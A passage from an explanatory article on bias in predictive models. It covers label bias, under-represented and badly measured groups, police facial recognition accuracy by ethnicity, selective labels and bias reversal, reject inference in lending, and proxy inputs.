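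Larger experiments usually need artificial bias. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, took real results from online courses (one had 7,040 students), treated them as correct, and lowered men's scores by varying amounts before converting them into passes and fails. The researchers trained models on the altered results, with and without methods for correcting bias, and tested them on both versions. The two methods that did best on the original results scored poorly on the altered ones, which is consistent with the b(X)² calculation.

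Three other methods did well on the altered results but were much less accurate on the original ones. One of these removed sex from the inputs. Men made up 82% of the students on this course, so the men's lowered results probably reduced the predictions for women as well.

On another course, where fewer than 12% of the students were men, lowering the men's scores barely changed the models' overall performance, even when Legast and colleagues tested the models on the correct results. The harm was visible only when they compared men with women. A test with true outcomes can therefore miss the problem if it reports a single average.

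A biased test can also show a trend in the wrong direction. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes a "biased ruler effect" in an experiment with photographs of faces. The researchers shrank the outlines in a share of the women's images but none of the men's, then trained a model to draw outlines. They scored it by how much its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines. As that share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men's and women's scores fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the altered outlines, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original ones.

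### Finding the error

The most direct remedy is to measure the target outcome for some people. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that fairness papers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small to train a model can still be large enough to compare models. The employer in the example could pick 20 people at random from the 300 in B who passed the skills test but got a bad verdict, and give them a trial. All 20 would prove qualified. Someone other than the original managers would have to judge the trial, because those managers might repeat their mistakes.

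An experiment may still measure bias when nobody can measure the target. Economists sent about 40,000 invented résumés to more than 13,000 job openings in 11 US cities. They made the résumés comparable in skill and experience but varied the applicant's age. Younger applicants got a callback 19% of the time and older ones 14%. Since the two groups were equally qualified, the gap measures discrimination.

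Sariola, Button and colleagues used these data to test hiring models in *The Illusion of Fairness*. Before training one model, they removed enough rejected older applicants from the training data to equalise the callback rates of older and younger applicants. When they tested it against the employers' actual decisions, its false positive rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants, which suggested that it favoured them. They then repaired the test outcomes by estimating how much age had affected each decision and changing the decisions it had probably influenced most, until both groups had equal callback rates. Against the repaired outcomes, the same model's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants. The repair is an estimate, because nobody knows which of the invented applicants deserved a callback. The models also predicted callbacks only slightly better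 than chance.

A second record with different faults can also help. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, 2024) study when this works. Suppose the second record depends on the target outcome, and people with the same target outcome have the same second record on average, whatever their group. If two groups with the same score then differ on average in the second record, they must also differ in the target outcome. The comparison of chronic illness among hospital patients with equal cost-based scores is an example. Finding no difference is less informative, since a noisy second record can hide a real difference in the target outcome. The developer also needs outside knowledge to decide which of the two records to trust.

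Sensitivity analysis finds how wrong the records would have to be to change a decision, and it needs no new measurements. In the example, 500 people in B passed the skills test, and the files list 200 of them as qualified. Accepting all 500 is more accurate than rejecting them if more than 250 are qualified. The employer therefore needs to know only whether the managers wrongly rated more than 50 of the other 300 as unqualified, not the managers' exact error rate. Varying ρ in the felony data served the same purpose.

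Developers can also look for individual records that are likely to be wrong. The method in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) starts from a model's mistakes on test cases and estimates how each error would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. It flags examples that would make the errors worse as possibly wrong.

The researchers first tested the method on images of handwritten fours and nines, after relabelling 20% of the nines in the training data as fours. At one threshold, it caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. It did much worse on chest X-rays, where the researchers had relabelled as clear 20% of the scans that showed fluid around the lungs. For one misread scan, only three of the ten most harmful training examples had a wrong label. The developer also needs correct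 outcomes for the test cases to tell which predictions are mistakes.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes an audit that doesn't need correct outcomes. It trains a model on part of the data, then looks for places in the rest where the model's confident predictions differ from the recorded outlines. In the face photographs, the suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 15.0% when half were altered, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. When the researchers altered the outlines for all the women, the signal weakened because the model had learned to reproduce the altered outlines, so its predictions differed less from them.

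## Groups that are rare or badly measured in the data

A model can misjudge a group even when every recorded outcome is correct. One possible cause is under-representation, where the training data contain too few examples of the group, or too few of one kind of case within it. A lender with files on 1,000 rural borrowers, only five of whom defaulted, can learn very little about which rural borrowers default. Another possible cause is noisy inputs, which carry less information about the outcome for one group than for others. Noisy inputs can affect a group of any size, and collecting more files of the same kind does not make them less noisy.

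### Why average error favours the majority

Suppose job applicants take a test, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the larger group, which makes up 90% of applicants, everyone who scores above 50 can do the job and nobody else can. In the smaller group the dividing line is 70, perhaps because its members had coaching for the test. If the model has to use one cut-off for everybody, these are some of the options:

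| Cut-off | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| 60 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70 | 80% | 100% | 82% |

A model trained for the lowest average error sets the cut-off at 50, because each point above that would correct 1% of the predictions for the smaller group but make 1% wrong for the larger group, which has nine times as many people. The best cut-off would still be 50 if the smaller group made up 49% of applicants. All the mistakes are also of the same kind. Here the model accepts people who cannot do the job, but if the smaller group's dividing line were 30, it would reject people who can.

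Doubling the number of applicants would not move the cut-off unless the proportions changed. A model that also had the group as an input could learn both dividing lines, given enough people from the smaller group. With 20 of them, the scores are about five points apart, so the model could locate that group's line only to within about five points. With 200, it could locate the line to within half a point. For this kind of model, the number of examples from the smaller group matters more than their share of the dataset.

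If the dividing line is 50 in both groups, however, a model trained only on the larger group makes no mistakes about the smaller one. A group's rarity does little harm when the same rule works for every group, so counting the people from each group in the data is not enough to tell whether there is a problem.

### When the inputs say less about some people

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and in each group 700 would repay. Applicants in group A have long credit histories, which divide them into 500 people with a 95% chance of repaying and 500 with a 45% chance. Applicants in group B have only a phone contract on file, and their files are all alike, so the best available estimate for each of them is a 70% chance of repaying.

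A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment accepts 500 people from group A, of whom 475 repay. It accepts nobody from group B because everyone in B scores 0.70, although 700 of them would have repaid. The groups are the same size, the recorded outcomes are correct and the scores are calibrated for both groups. Adding a million more files like B's would not change the score, but adding records of rent payments might help identify who would repay.

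In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores in the US mortgage market predicted default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers. The main reason was that these borrowers' credit reports contained less useful information, often because they had "thin files" with few past loans. How developers had fitted the scoring models mattered much less. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally precise would cut the disparity in approval rates by about half. The estimate relies on a model of how lenders make decisions and on assumptions about how people would have repaid loans they never received.

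Medical devices can also measure some groups badly. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) cites a study in which these devices missed low oxygen levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model that knew patients' race could learn to correct the readings if they were too high by the same amount for every Black patient, but not if the error varied unpredictably from patient to patient. If a developer trains a model to predict the oximeter's reading, for example to adjust a ventilator, the error becomes label bias because it is in the recorded outcome.

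### Face recognition

Much of the concern about under-representation comes from research on faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying people as male or female from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In two collections of face images that researchers often used at the time, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, so under-representation was a plausible but unproven explanation of the errors.

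In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 vendors. These algorithms identify people rather than classify their sex. With some, Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified, according to the trade publication ID Tech. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data contributed to the gap in others. The tests don't cover the many algorithms released since then.

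Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. A police search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database, so even a low false match rate can produce many false matches. If the rate is one in a million and the comparisons are independent, a search of 100,000 photographs of other people has about a 10% chance of producing at least one false match, and a search of a million has a 63% chance. For a group whose false match rate is ten times as high, a search of 100,000 photographs has a 63% chance.

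### The tests of British police software

British police use software made by the company Cognitec to compare images of unknown suspects, for example from security cameras, with photographs taken in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software on photographs of 401 volunteers. The database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was not in the database, so any match was false. The table shows how often these searches returned at least one false match, and how often the software found volunteers who were in the database:

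| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would produce a false match, compared with about four for Black men and fewer than one for white people. A false match directly affects the similar-looking person in the database, who may now become a suspect, rather than the person in the image that the police are searching with.

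Part of the gap resembles the problem of using a single cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.85, the software found 99.2% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database and returned a false match in 0.2% of the other searches. At 0.80, it found 98.7% of the white volunteers who were in the database and returned a false match in 0.04% of the other searches. A somewhat higher cut-off for Asian faces would therefore bring the results close together.

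Adjusting the threshold would help less with Black faces. At 0.80, the software found 99.2% of the Black volunteers in the database, with a false match rate of 5.5% per search. For white volunteers, a threshold of 0.75 gave almost the same success rate (99.1%) with less than half the false match rate (2.4%). The software seems to be worse at telling Black people apart, but the comparison is rough because there were only 111 Black volunteers. The test did not investigate whether the software's training data caused the gap.

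The demographic mix of the people police search for also matters, because most false matches come from the same demographic group as the person in the image. The laboratory calculated what would happen if searches had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as arrests, in which about 82% of people were white. White people would make up 63% of the top-ranked false matches with no threshold, but 43% with a threshold of 0.70, with Asian and Black people making up most of the rest. The threshold reduced the number of false matches for every group but made the imbalance worse.

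### What happens when police use the software

The police database is much larger than the one in the test. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police search it about 25,000 times a month. A larger database gives each search more chances to produce a false match. The Home Office also states that the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches at the setting the police use. Given the table, this implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

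The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold that would greatly reduce the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained about getting fewer leads, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been false, but these figures do not show how many.

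The Home Office relies on a trained operator and an investigating officer to catch the errors. They are supposed to check every match and look for other evidence before acting. These checks sometimes fail. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after the software flagged him. The force acknowledged that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves.

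In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match is a lead, not evidence, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Earlier that month, the Home Office had announced plans for an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

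Better software may remove much of the conflict between finding suspects and avoiding false matches. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had significantly less bias than the one the police were using (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of the algorithm with the same volunteers. Across a range of thresholds, it found every volunteer who was in the database and produced no false matches for any group.

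Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a threshold strict enough to miss 5% of people overall, the Idemia algorithm found 97.4% of Asian volunteers, 95.2% of white volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers. The test photographs were also generally good quality, unlike many security camera images, so results in practice could be worse.

### Removing a group from the training data

Differences in accuracy between groups do not show how much under-representation contributes to them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested this directly in seven datasets by removing some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data but keeping the group in the test data. In separate experiments, the researchers kept the whole group but changed some of its positive outcomes to negative, which creates label bias.

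They then calculated what share of the actual positives each model identified in the advantaged group and in the disadvantaged group. The table shows the difference between the two shares, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

| Prediction and groups | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
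| High income, by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low-crime community, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit risk, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest disease, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin condition, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing a whole group made the gap clearly larger in only two of the eight comparisons, both between men and women. In the income data, removing 80% of the women left the gap at 9 points, and it grew to 21 only when the researchers removed them all. Apparently the model could learn enough from the remaining fifth. Changing outcomes generally did much more damage.

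These results make sense if roughly the same rule works for both groups in most of the datasets, which may not be true elsewhere. The test data also used the original recorded outcomes, which may have had label bias. The researchers warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

One suggestion is that developers with few good records from a disadvantaged group should use them mainly for testing. But a very small test sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model predicts correctly for 80% of a group, a test on 20 members could easily show 70% or 90% accuracy.

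Label bias tended to do more harm when the inputs contained strong stand-in features, which reveal group membership without naming it. A model that cannot tell the groups apart cannot easily give lower scores to just one of them. The chest X-rays revealed a patient's sex almost perfectly, and changing all the women's positive outcomes widened the gap by 47 points. In the employment data, where the inputs predicted race poorly, the equivalent change widened the gap by only four points.

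### When more data makes predictions worse

The researchers also combined the two problems. When they changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes, removing the group gave a smaller gap than keeping it in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences were no larger than the variation between runs, so the experiment is stronger evidence that adding a mislabelled group can fail to help than that it does harm.

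Adding records from a badly measured group can make a model less accurate. In the earlier example, the employer's managers recorded 60% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. A model trained only on group A would accept everyone who passed the skills test and make no mistakes in either group.

Now suppose the employer adds files from B, and the model's inputs don't include an applicant's group. With 500 qualified people from A and more than 2,500 from B, the score for passing the test drops below the cut-off of 0.5, so the model rejects every qualified applicant in both groups.

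The extra data do harm here because the errors go in one direction and the rule that works for group A already worked for group B. If B needed a different rule, training only on A would also produce mistakes, and the employer would need more accurate verdicts on B's applicants.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when developers collect more data without noticing label bias. They used methods that choose which examples to label next, including some designed to make a model fairer. In one experiment, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers simulated a target outcome by changing some women's recorded incomes from low to high until women and men had the same share of high incomes. They trained the model on the unchanged records, starting with ten people and adding up to 200 more.

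The model was more accurate for women than for men when tested against the records, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But it was less accurate for women when tested against the simulated target, and that gap widened with more data. A method that collected extra data for whichever group had the lower accuracy on the records would therefore have collected it mostly for men.

The result was similar for a model that learned to detect offensive language in 1,471 Twitter posts, some of them in African American English. Li and colleagues had labels from about ten people for each post. They trained the model on the label from the person whose judgements were most unequal between dialects, and treated the labels from an earlier, more careful study as correct. As the model learned from more posts, the difference in accuracy between dialects narrowed when measured against the biased labels but widened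 when measured against the correct ones. This was a worst case, since most developers would not choose the most biased annotator for every post.

### The EU's rule on training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. Developers must look for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them.

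The Act does not specify how many examples of a group are enough. A fixed number would be hard to justify, because the number needed depends on how much the groups differ and how informative the inputs are. The requirement that data suit the intended purpose also matters for label bias, since hospital bills can be free of errors and still be a poor measure of illness.

The EU had planned to apply these requirements from 2 August 2026. Its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

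## Outcomes known only for people someone selected

A dataset can include plenty of people from every group, record their outcomes correctly, and still make a model's predictions inaccurate. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. An employer sees the work only of people it hires, and police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search. Outcomes that are known only for people an earlier decision-maker chose are called selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare, where placement in foster care is observed only in cases that an agency decided to investigate.

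Selective labels differ from label bias, which puts wrong outcomes in the records. With selective labels, every recorded outcome can be correct, but the people who have one are a skewed sample. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never happen. An unsearched pedestrian either has contraband or doesn't, so the outcome exists but is hidden. A rejected applicant has no loan to repay, so the target outcome is hypothetical, namely whether the applicant would have repaid if approved.

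Outcomes can be missing for most of the population. In 2012 the American online lender Lending Club issued 53,367 of the loans studied in *Hidden Tails* (2026) and rejected 337,277 applications. About 46% of all applications had a credit score below 660, and none of those led to a loan.

### Searching two identical groups

Suppose two identical groups, A and B, each contain 1,000 pedestrians. In each group, 500 people look suspicious to the police, and 150 of them (30%) carry contraband, as do 50 of the other 500 (10%). The true rate is therefore 20% in both groups.

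The police are prejudiced against B. They search everyone in B, but only the suspicious-looking people in A. Nobody records a person's manner, so the only input a model can use is the group. Its predictions depend on what the developer does about the 500 people in A whom nobody searched:

| The model predicts | People in the training data | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | Those searched | 30% | 20% |
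| Contraband, with unsearched people recorded as clean | Everyone | 15% | 20% |
| The decision to search | Everyone | 50% | 100% |

The first model favours B, the group the police were prejudiced against. The police searched more people in B, including many who looked harmless, and this lowered the average rate of contraband found in B's searches. The second model is biased against B, as the police were, because the developer recorded 50 people in A who carry contraband as clean. Filling in missing outcomes this way turns selective labels into label bias. The third model reproduces the police's decisions.

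For A, the first model's prediction of contraband is ten points too high and the second's is five points too low. The squared error on the target, which could be as low as 0.160, is 0.165 for the first model and about 0.161 for the second, so the second model is slightly more accurate even though it inherits the prejudice. Even errors that are small on average can decide who gets searched. If police used the first model and searched everyone with a score above 25%, they would search all of A and none of B. If they used the second with a cut-off of 18%, they would search all of B and none of A.

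An ordinary test would not reveal the first model's error, because the files held back for testing also contain only people whom the police searched. Of those in A, 30% had contraband, as the model predicted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that such a test measures a model's error only for people whom earlier decisions brought into the data.

### Rambachan and Roth's theorems

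Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out* that the opposite of the title can happen, and worked out when. Critics of predictive models often use the title phrase to summarise the problem.

In the mathematical model, a police officer sees a pedestrian's race, some features that will end up in the data (such as age and location) and others that will not (such as manner). The officer uses all of these to estimate the chance of contraband, and searches if the estimate is at least c, which represents the downside of a search. For Black pedestrians, a prejudiced officer lowers the threshold to c − τ, where a larger τ represents greater prejudice.

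Rambachan and Roth then ask what happens to the predictions for Black pedestrians with any given set of recorded features as τ grows:

- If the model predicts contraband and learns only from people whom officers searched, the predicted risk falls or stays the same. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.
- If it predicts the officers' decision to search, using data on everyone, the prediction rises or stays the same.
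- If it predicts contraband, using data on everyone and counting unsearched people as clean, the prediction again rises or stays the same.

Predictions for white pedestrians don't change in any of the three cases. The proofs use the fact that lowering the threshold adds searches of people whom the officer considers less risky than anyone already searched with the same recorded features. These searches can only increase the total number of searches and finds, and can only reduce the share of searches that find something.

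Hiring works the same way, except that prejudice against a group leaves fewer records of it, not more. Say half the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, interview well. Of these, 90% would do the job well, compared with 50% of the rest. A manager hires everyone from A but only the good interviewees from B. Among the people hired, 70% of A and 90% of B do well, so a model without the interview results predicts that 90% of applicants from B would do well, when only 70% would. Prejudice against B causes this error, whereas in the police example it made the prediction for B correct.

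*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds in a theoretical analysis that when the manager's prejudice is low, this reversing model serves the firm better than one that copies the manager. When the prejudice is greater, the copying model serves the firm better.

The theorems only compare more prejudice with less, so they do not imply that the group ends up better off than other groups or gets the scores it deserves.

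Rambachan and Roth also tried the idea on records of over 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They kept only stops that ended in a search, so they knew what the police had found each time. They fitted a model on one part of these data to predict contraband from everything available, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then "undid" half the searches in the rest of the data, removing those with a predicted risk below a threshold, which they set lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones. By varying the thresholds, they raised the Black share of the remaining searches from 80% to 95%.

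They then trained new models without the officer's reason. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model that predicted contraband among those searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. The experiment confirms that the effect persists with realistic inputs and limited data, but the prejudice was artificial, and the experiment doesn't include people whom the real officers never searched.

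### How realistic the conditions are

Bias reversal requires selective labels, a prejudiced decision-maker and information that the decision-maker had but the data lack.

Selective labels are very common. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, policing, student placement and financial auditing. But the model must also learn from the outcomes of the selected people, and many models don't. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring tools commonly train them on the human decision, and that some medical models treat a missing outcome as negative. In both cases, the model inherits the bias in the human decisions. The recorded outcomes must also be correct, which they would not be if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored it on white ones.

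There is good evidence that decision-makers treat equally risky people differently. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) estimate that New York judges' pre-trial release rate was 4.0 to 8.2 percentage points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. It is harder to establish why, which matters because Rambachan and Roth's theorems assume a decision-maker who judges risk well and sets a different threshold for one group. The theorems still hold if the judgements contain certain kinds of random error, but Rambachan and Roth warn that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may lead to other results.

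A police officer watching someone's behaviour or a judge holding a short hearing plausibly uses information that is not in the data, but a lender that automates its decisions is less likely to. If the lender used only inputs that are in the data, rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same inputs, and prejudice would not skew the averages.

Other biases can outweigh the reversal even when all the conditions for it seem to be present. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) trained a conventional model on data from New York defendants whom judges had released. The model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Much of this gap came from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier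 felony conviction than white defendants who posed the same risk.

Many developers leave race out of a model's inputs. Rambachan and Roth find that this makes no difference if the other inputs reveal race completely. If the other inputs reveal race only partly, leaving it out can increase or decrease the gap between the groups' average predictions.

### Estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid

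Lenders have tried for decades to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called "reject inference". The crudest method assumes that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, which is like recording everyone who wasn't searched as carrying nothing illegal. Another method fits a model to accepted borrowers and uses its scores to fill in outcomes for rejected applicants. This is valid if accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded inputs would have repaid equally often. Statisticians call outcomes that meet this condition "missing at random".

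Reweighting relies on the same assumption. It gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected applicants, which works only if such borrowers exist, and Lending Club accepted none with scores below 660. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-maker had no hidden information.

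Other methods allow for hidden information but need different assumptions. In parcelling, the lender assumes rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with similar scores, and has to guess how much riskier. The Heckman model estimates acceptance and repayment together, and relies on the assumption that the unrecorded influences on them follow a normal distribution.

Whether any of this helps is disputed. A conference abstract from the University of Edinburgh, *Reject Inference* (2025), describes one camp that puts any gains down to chance and another that considers them real but moderate. Most studies could not settle the matter because they tested the methods on accepted borrowers. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had something better: 1,967 small loans in Spain that the lender Monedo had approved at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with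 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way. The table shows how well models ranked the randomly approved applicants after different treatments of the rejected ones:

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC |
|---|---|
| Assume they would all default | 0.668 |
| Ignore them | 0.798 |
| Fill in outcomes from the accepted borrowers' model | 0.803 |
| Heckman model | 0.803 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 |
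| Reweighting | 0.804 |
| Fill in outcomes for a carefully selected few | 0.817 |

The last method is Kozodoi and colleagues' own. Assuming that every rejected applicant would default made the results much worse, and the other established methods were barely better than ignoring rejected applicants. Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so information missing from the data probably mattered little. Results might differ at a bank whose staff often override automated decisions.

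Knowing outcomes only for accepted borrowers distorted the testing of models more than the training. Tests on these borrowers typically gave an AUC about 0.12 away from the model's true value, several times the improvement from the best training method. The researchers reduced the error to about 0.01 by filling in rejected applicants' outcomes at random many times, with probabilities based on existing risk scores, and averaging the results. In a simulation, a test on accepted borrowers predicted that about 1% of future loans would default, when 21% did.

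Statisticians often cannot tell from existing records how much hidden information affected a lender's decisions. To find out, they need a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but did not itself influence acceptance. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a 2013 study he had co-written of 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable. Of all the characteristics on the bank's scorecard, this one had the least detectable influence on acceptance, but it was also almost useless for predicting repayment. None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics met both requirements, nor did any of the six that Bücker checked in 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014. This is unsurprising, because lenders base their decisions on whatever they find predicts repayment.

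A lender can avoid these assumptions by approving some applicants it would normally reject. In experiments on three datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Overall accuracy was highest with no such approvals, even though they improved the quality of the lender's rejections, so it was a poor guide to whether they were worthwhile.

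### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts cannot easily release defendants at random, but many assign cases to judges roughly at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of people, and a defendant whom one judge detained might have been released by another.

Arnold and colleagues imagine a judge who releases nearly everyone. The misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers look at how misconduct changes with the release rate among the most lenient real judges, and extend the pattern to a release rate of 100%. This method requires that cases are assigned to judges at random, that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, and that the pattern continues beyond the data.

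Kolesár and colleagues drop the last requirement and accept a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose a judge releases 90% of defendants, and 30% of those commit misconduct. That is 27% of all the judge's defendants. If the other 10% had been released, anywhere from none to all of them might have committed misconduct, so the rate for everyone is between 27% and 37%. If another judge releases 75% and 40% of them commit misconduct, the range is 30% to 55%. Both judges see the same mix of people, so the true rate must fall in both ranges, between 30% and 37%.

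Applied to about 595,000 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, the two approaches give these estimates:

| Misconduct rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Among those released | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| If judges released everyone, by extending the pattern | 40.0–43.6% | 33.5–36.2% |
| If judges released everyone, by ranges | 32.3–43.5% | 28.1–39.2% |

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again, so label bias may affect this measure too. The records of released defendants probably understate the risk in the whole population, because judges try to detain the riskiest people. In the stop-and-frisk example, the records overstated the risk, because police search the people they consider riskiest. When Arnold and colleagues corrected for the missing outcomes and removed the racial differences in the inputs, they estimated that their model's squared error was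 12.1% lower than the conventional model's.

Many studies of judges also assume monotonicity, which means that every more lenient judge would release anyone a stricter judge releases. Judges would then rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release. Statistical tests often reject this assumption. Neither of the two approaches needs it to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone.

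A more modest reform, requiring the strictest 90% of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%, is harder to assess. Kolesár and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the misconduct rate among the extra people released could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the strict judges might choose people whom no judge releases today. They then used data from São Paulo, where panels of judges rule on the same cases, to limit how often judges could plausibly disagree. For Black defendants, this narrowed the range to 45–58%, before allowing for sampling error.

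## Design choices that carry bias into a model

Developers rarely control the past decisions that shaped their records, such as whom a bank lent to or which illnesses a hospital's doctors missed. But they choose which outcome to predict, as the makers of the hospital software did when they chose cost. They also choose the inputs and their form, whether to fit one model or several, the cut-off, and the measure used to select a model. Each choice affects how much of a distortion in the records reaches the predictions.

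### Inputs that stand in for a group

Deleting race or sex from the inputs often achieves little, because stand-in features reveal it anyway. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending. Several inputs can reveal a lot together even if each reveals little. Suppose half of all applicants belong to a group, and five unrelated inputs each have a value that is twice as common inside the group as outside it. An applicant with one of these values has a 67% chance of belonging to the group. Each further value doubles the odds, so an applicant with all five has a 97% chance.

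Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, says lenders look for such inputs by combining judgement with measures such as correlation, and that some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Correlation can miss an input that identifies only a few people. For example, membership of a women's chess club correlates weakly with sex, because few women belong to one, but it reveals the sex of everyone who lists it.

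A simple alternative is to flag an input if any of its values makes it at least 95% likely that an applicant belongs to a particular group. For a group that makes up half of applicants, a value must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside to trigger the flag. For a group that makes up 3%, it must be 614 times as common, so the rule would rarely protect small groups. Sharma proposes requiring the same ratio for every group.

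Lenders typically delete the inputs they flag, which makes their predictions worse. For example, the length of a credit history helps predict repayment but can reveal that an applicant is old. Sharma suggests trimming such values so that the input stays somewhat useful without identifying older people. But the proposed test examines one input at a time, so combinations of inputs can still reveal which applicants are older.

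A model that can infer someone's group doesn't necessarily use that information. Fitting gives weight to an input only if it helps predict the recorded outcome. In the earlier employer example, an applicant's group helped predict that outcome only because the managers had misjudged group B, and a postcode that revealed the group would have helped just as much.

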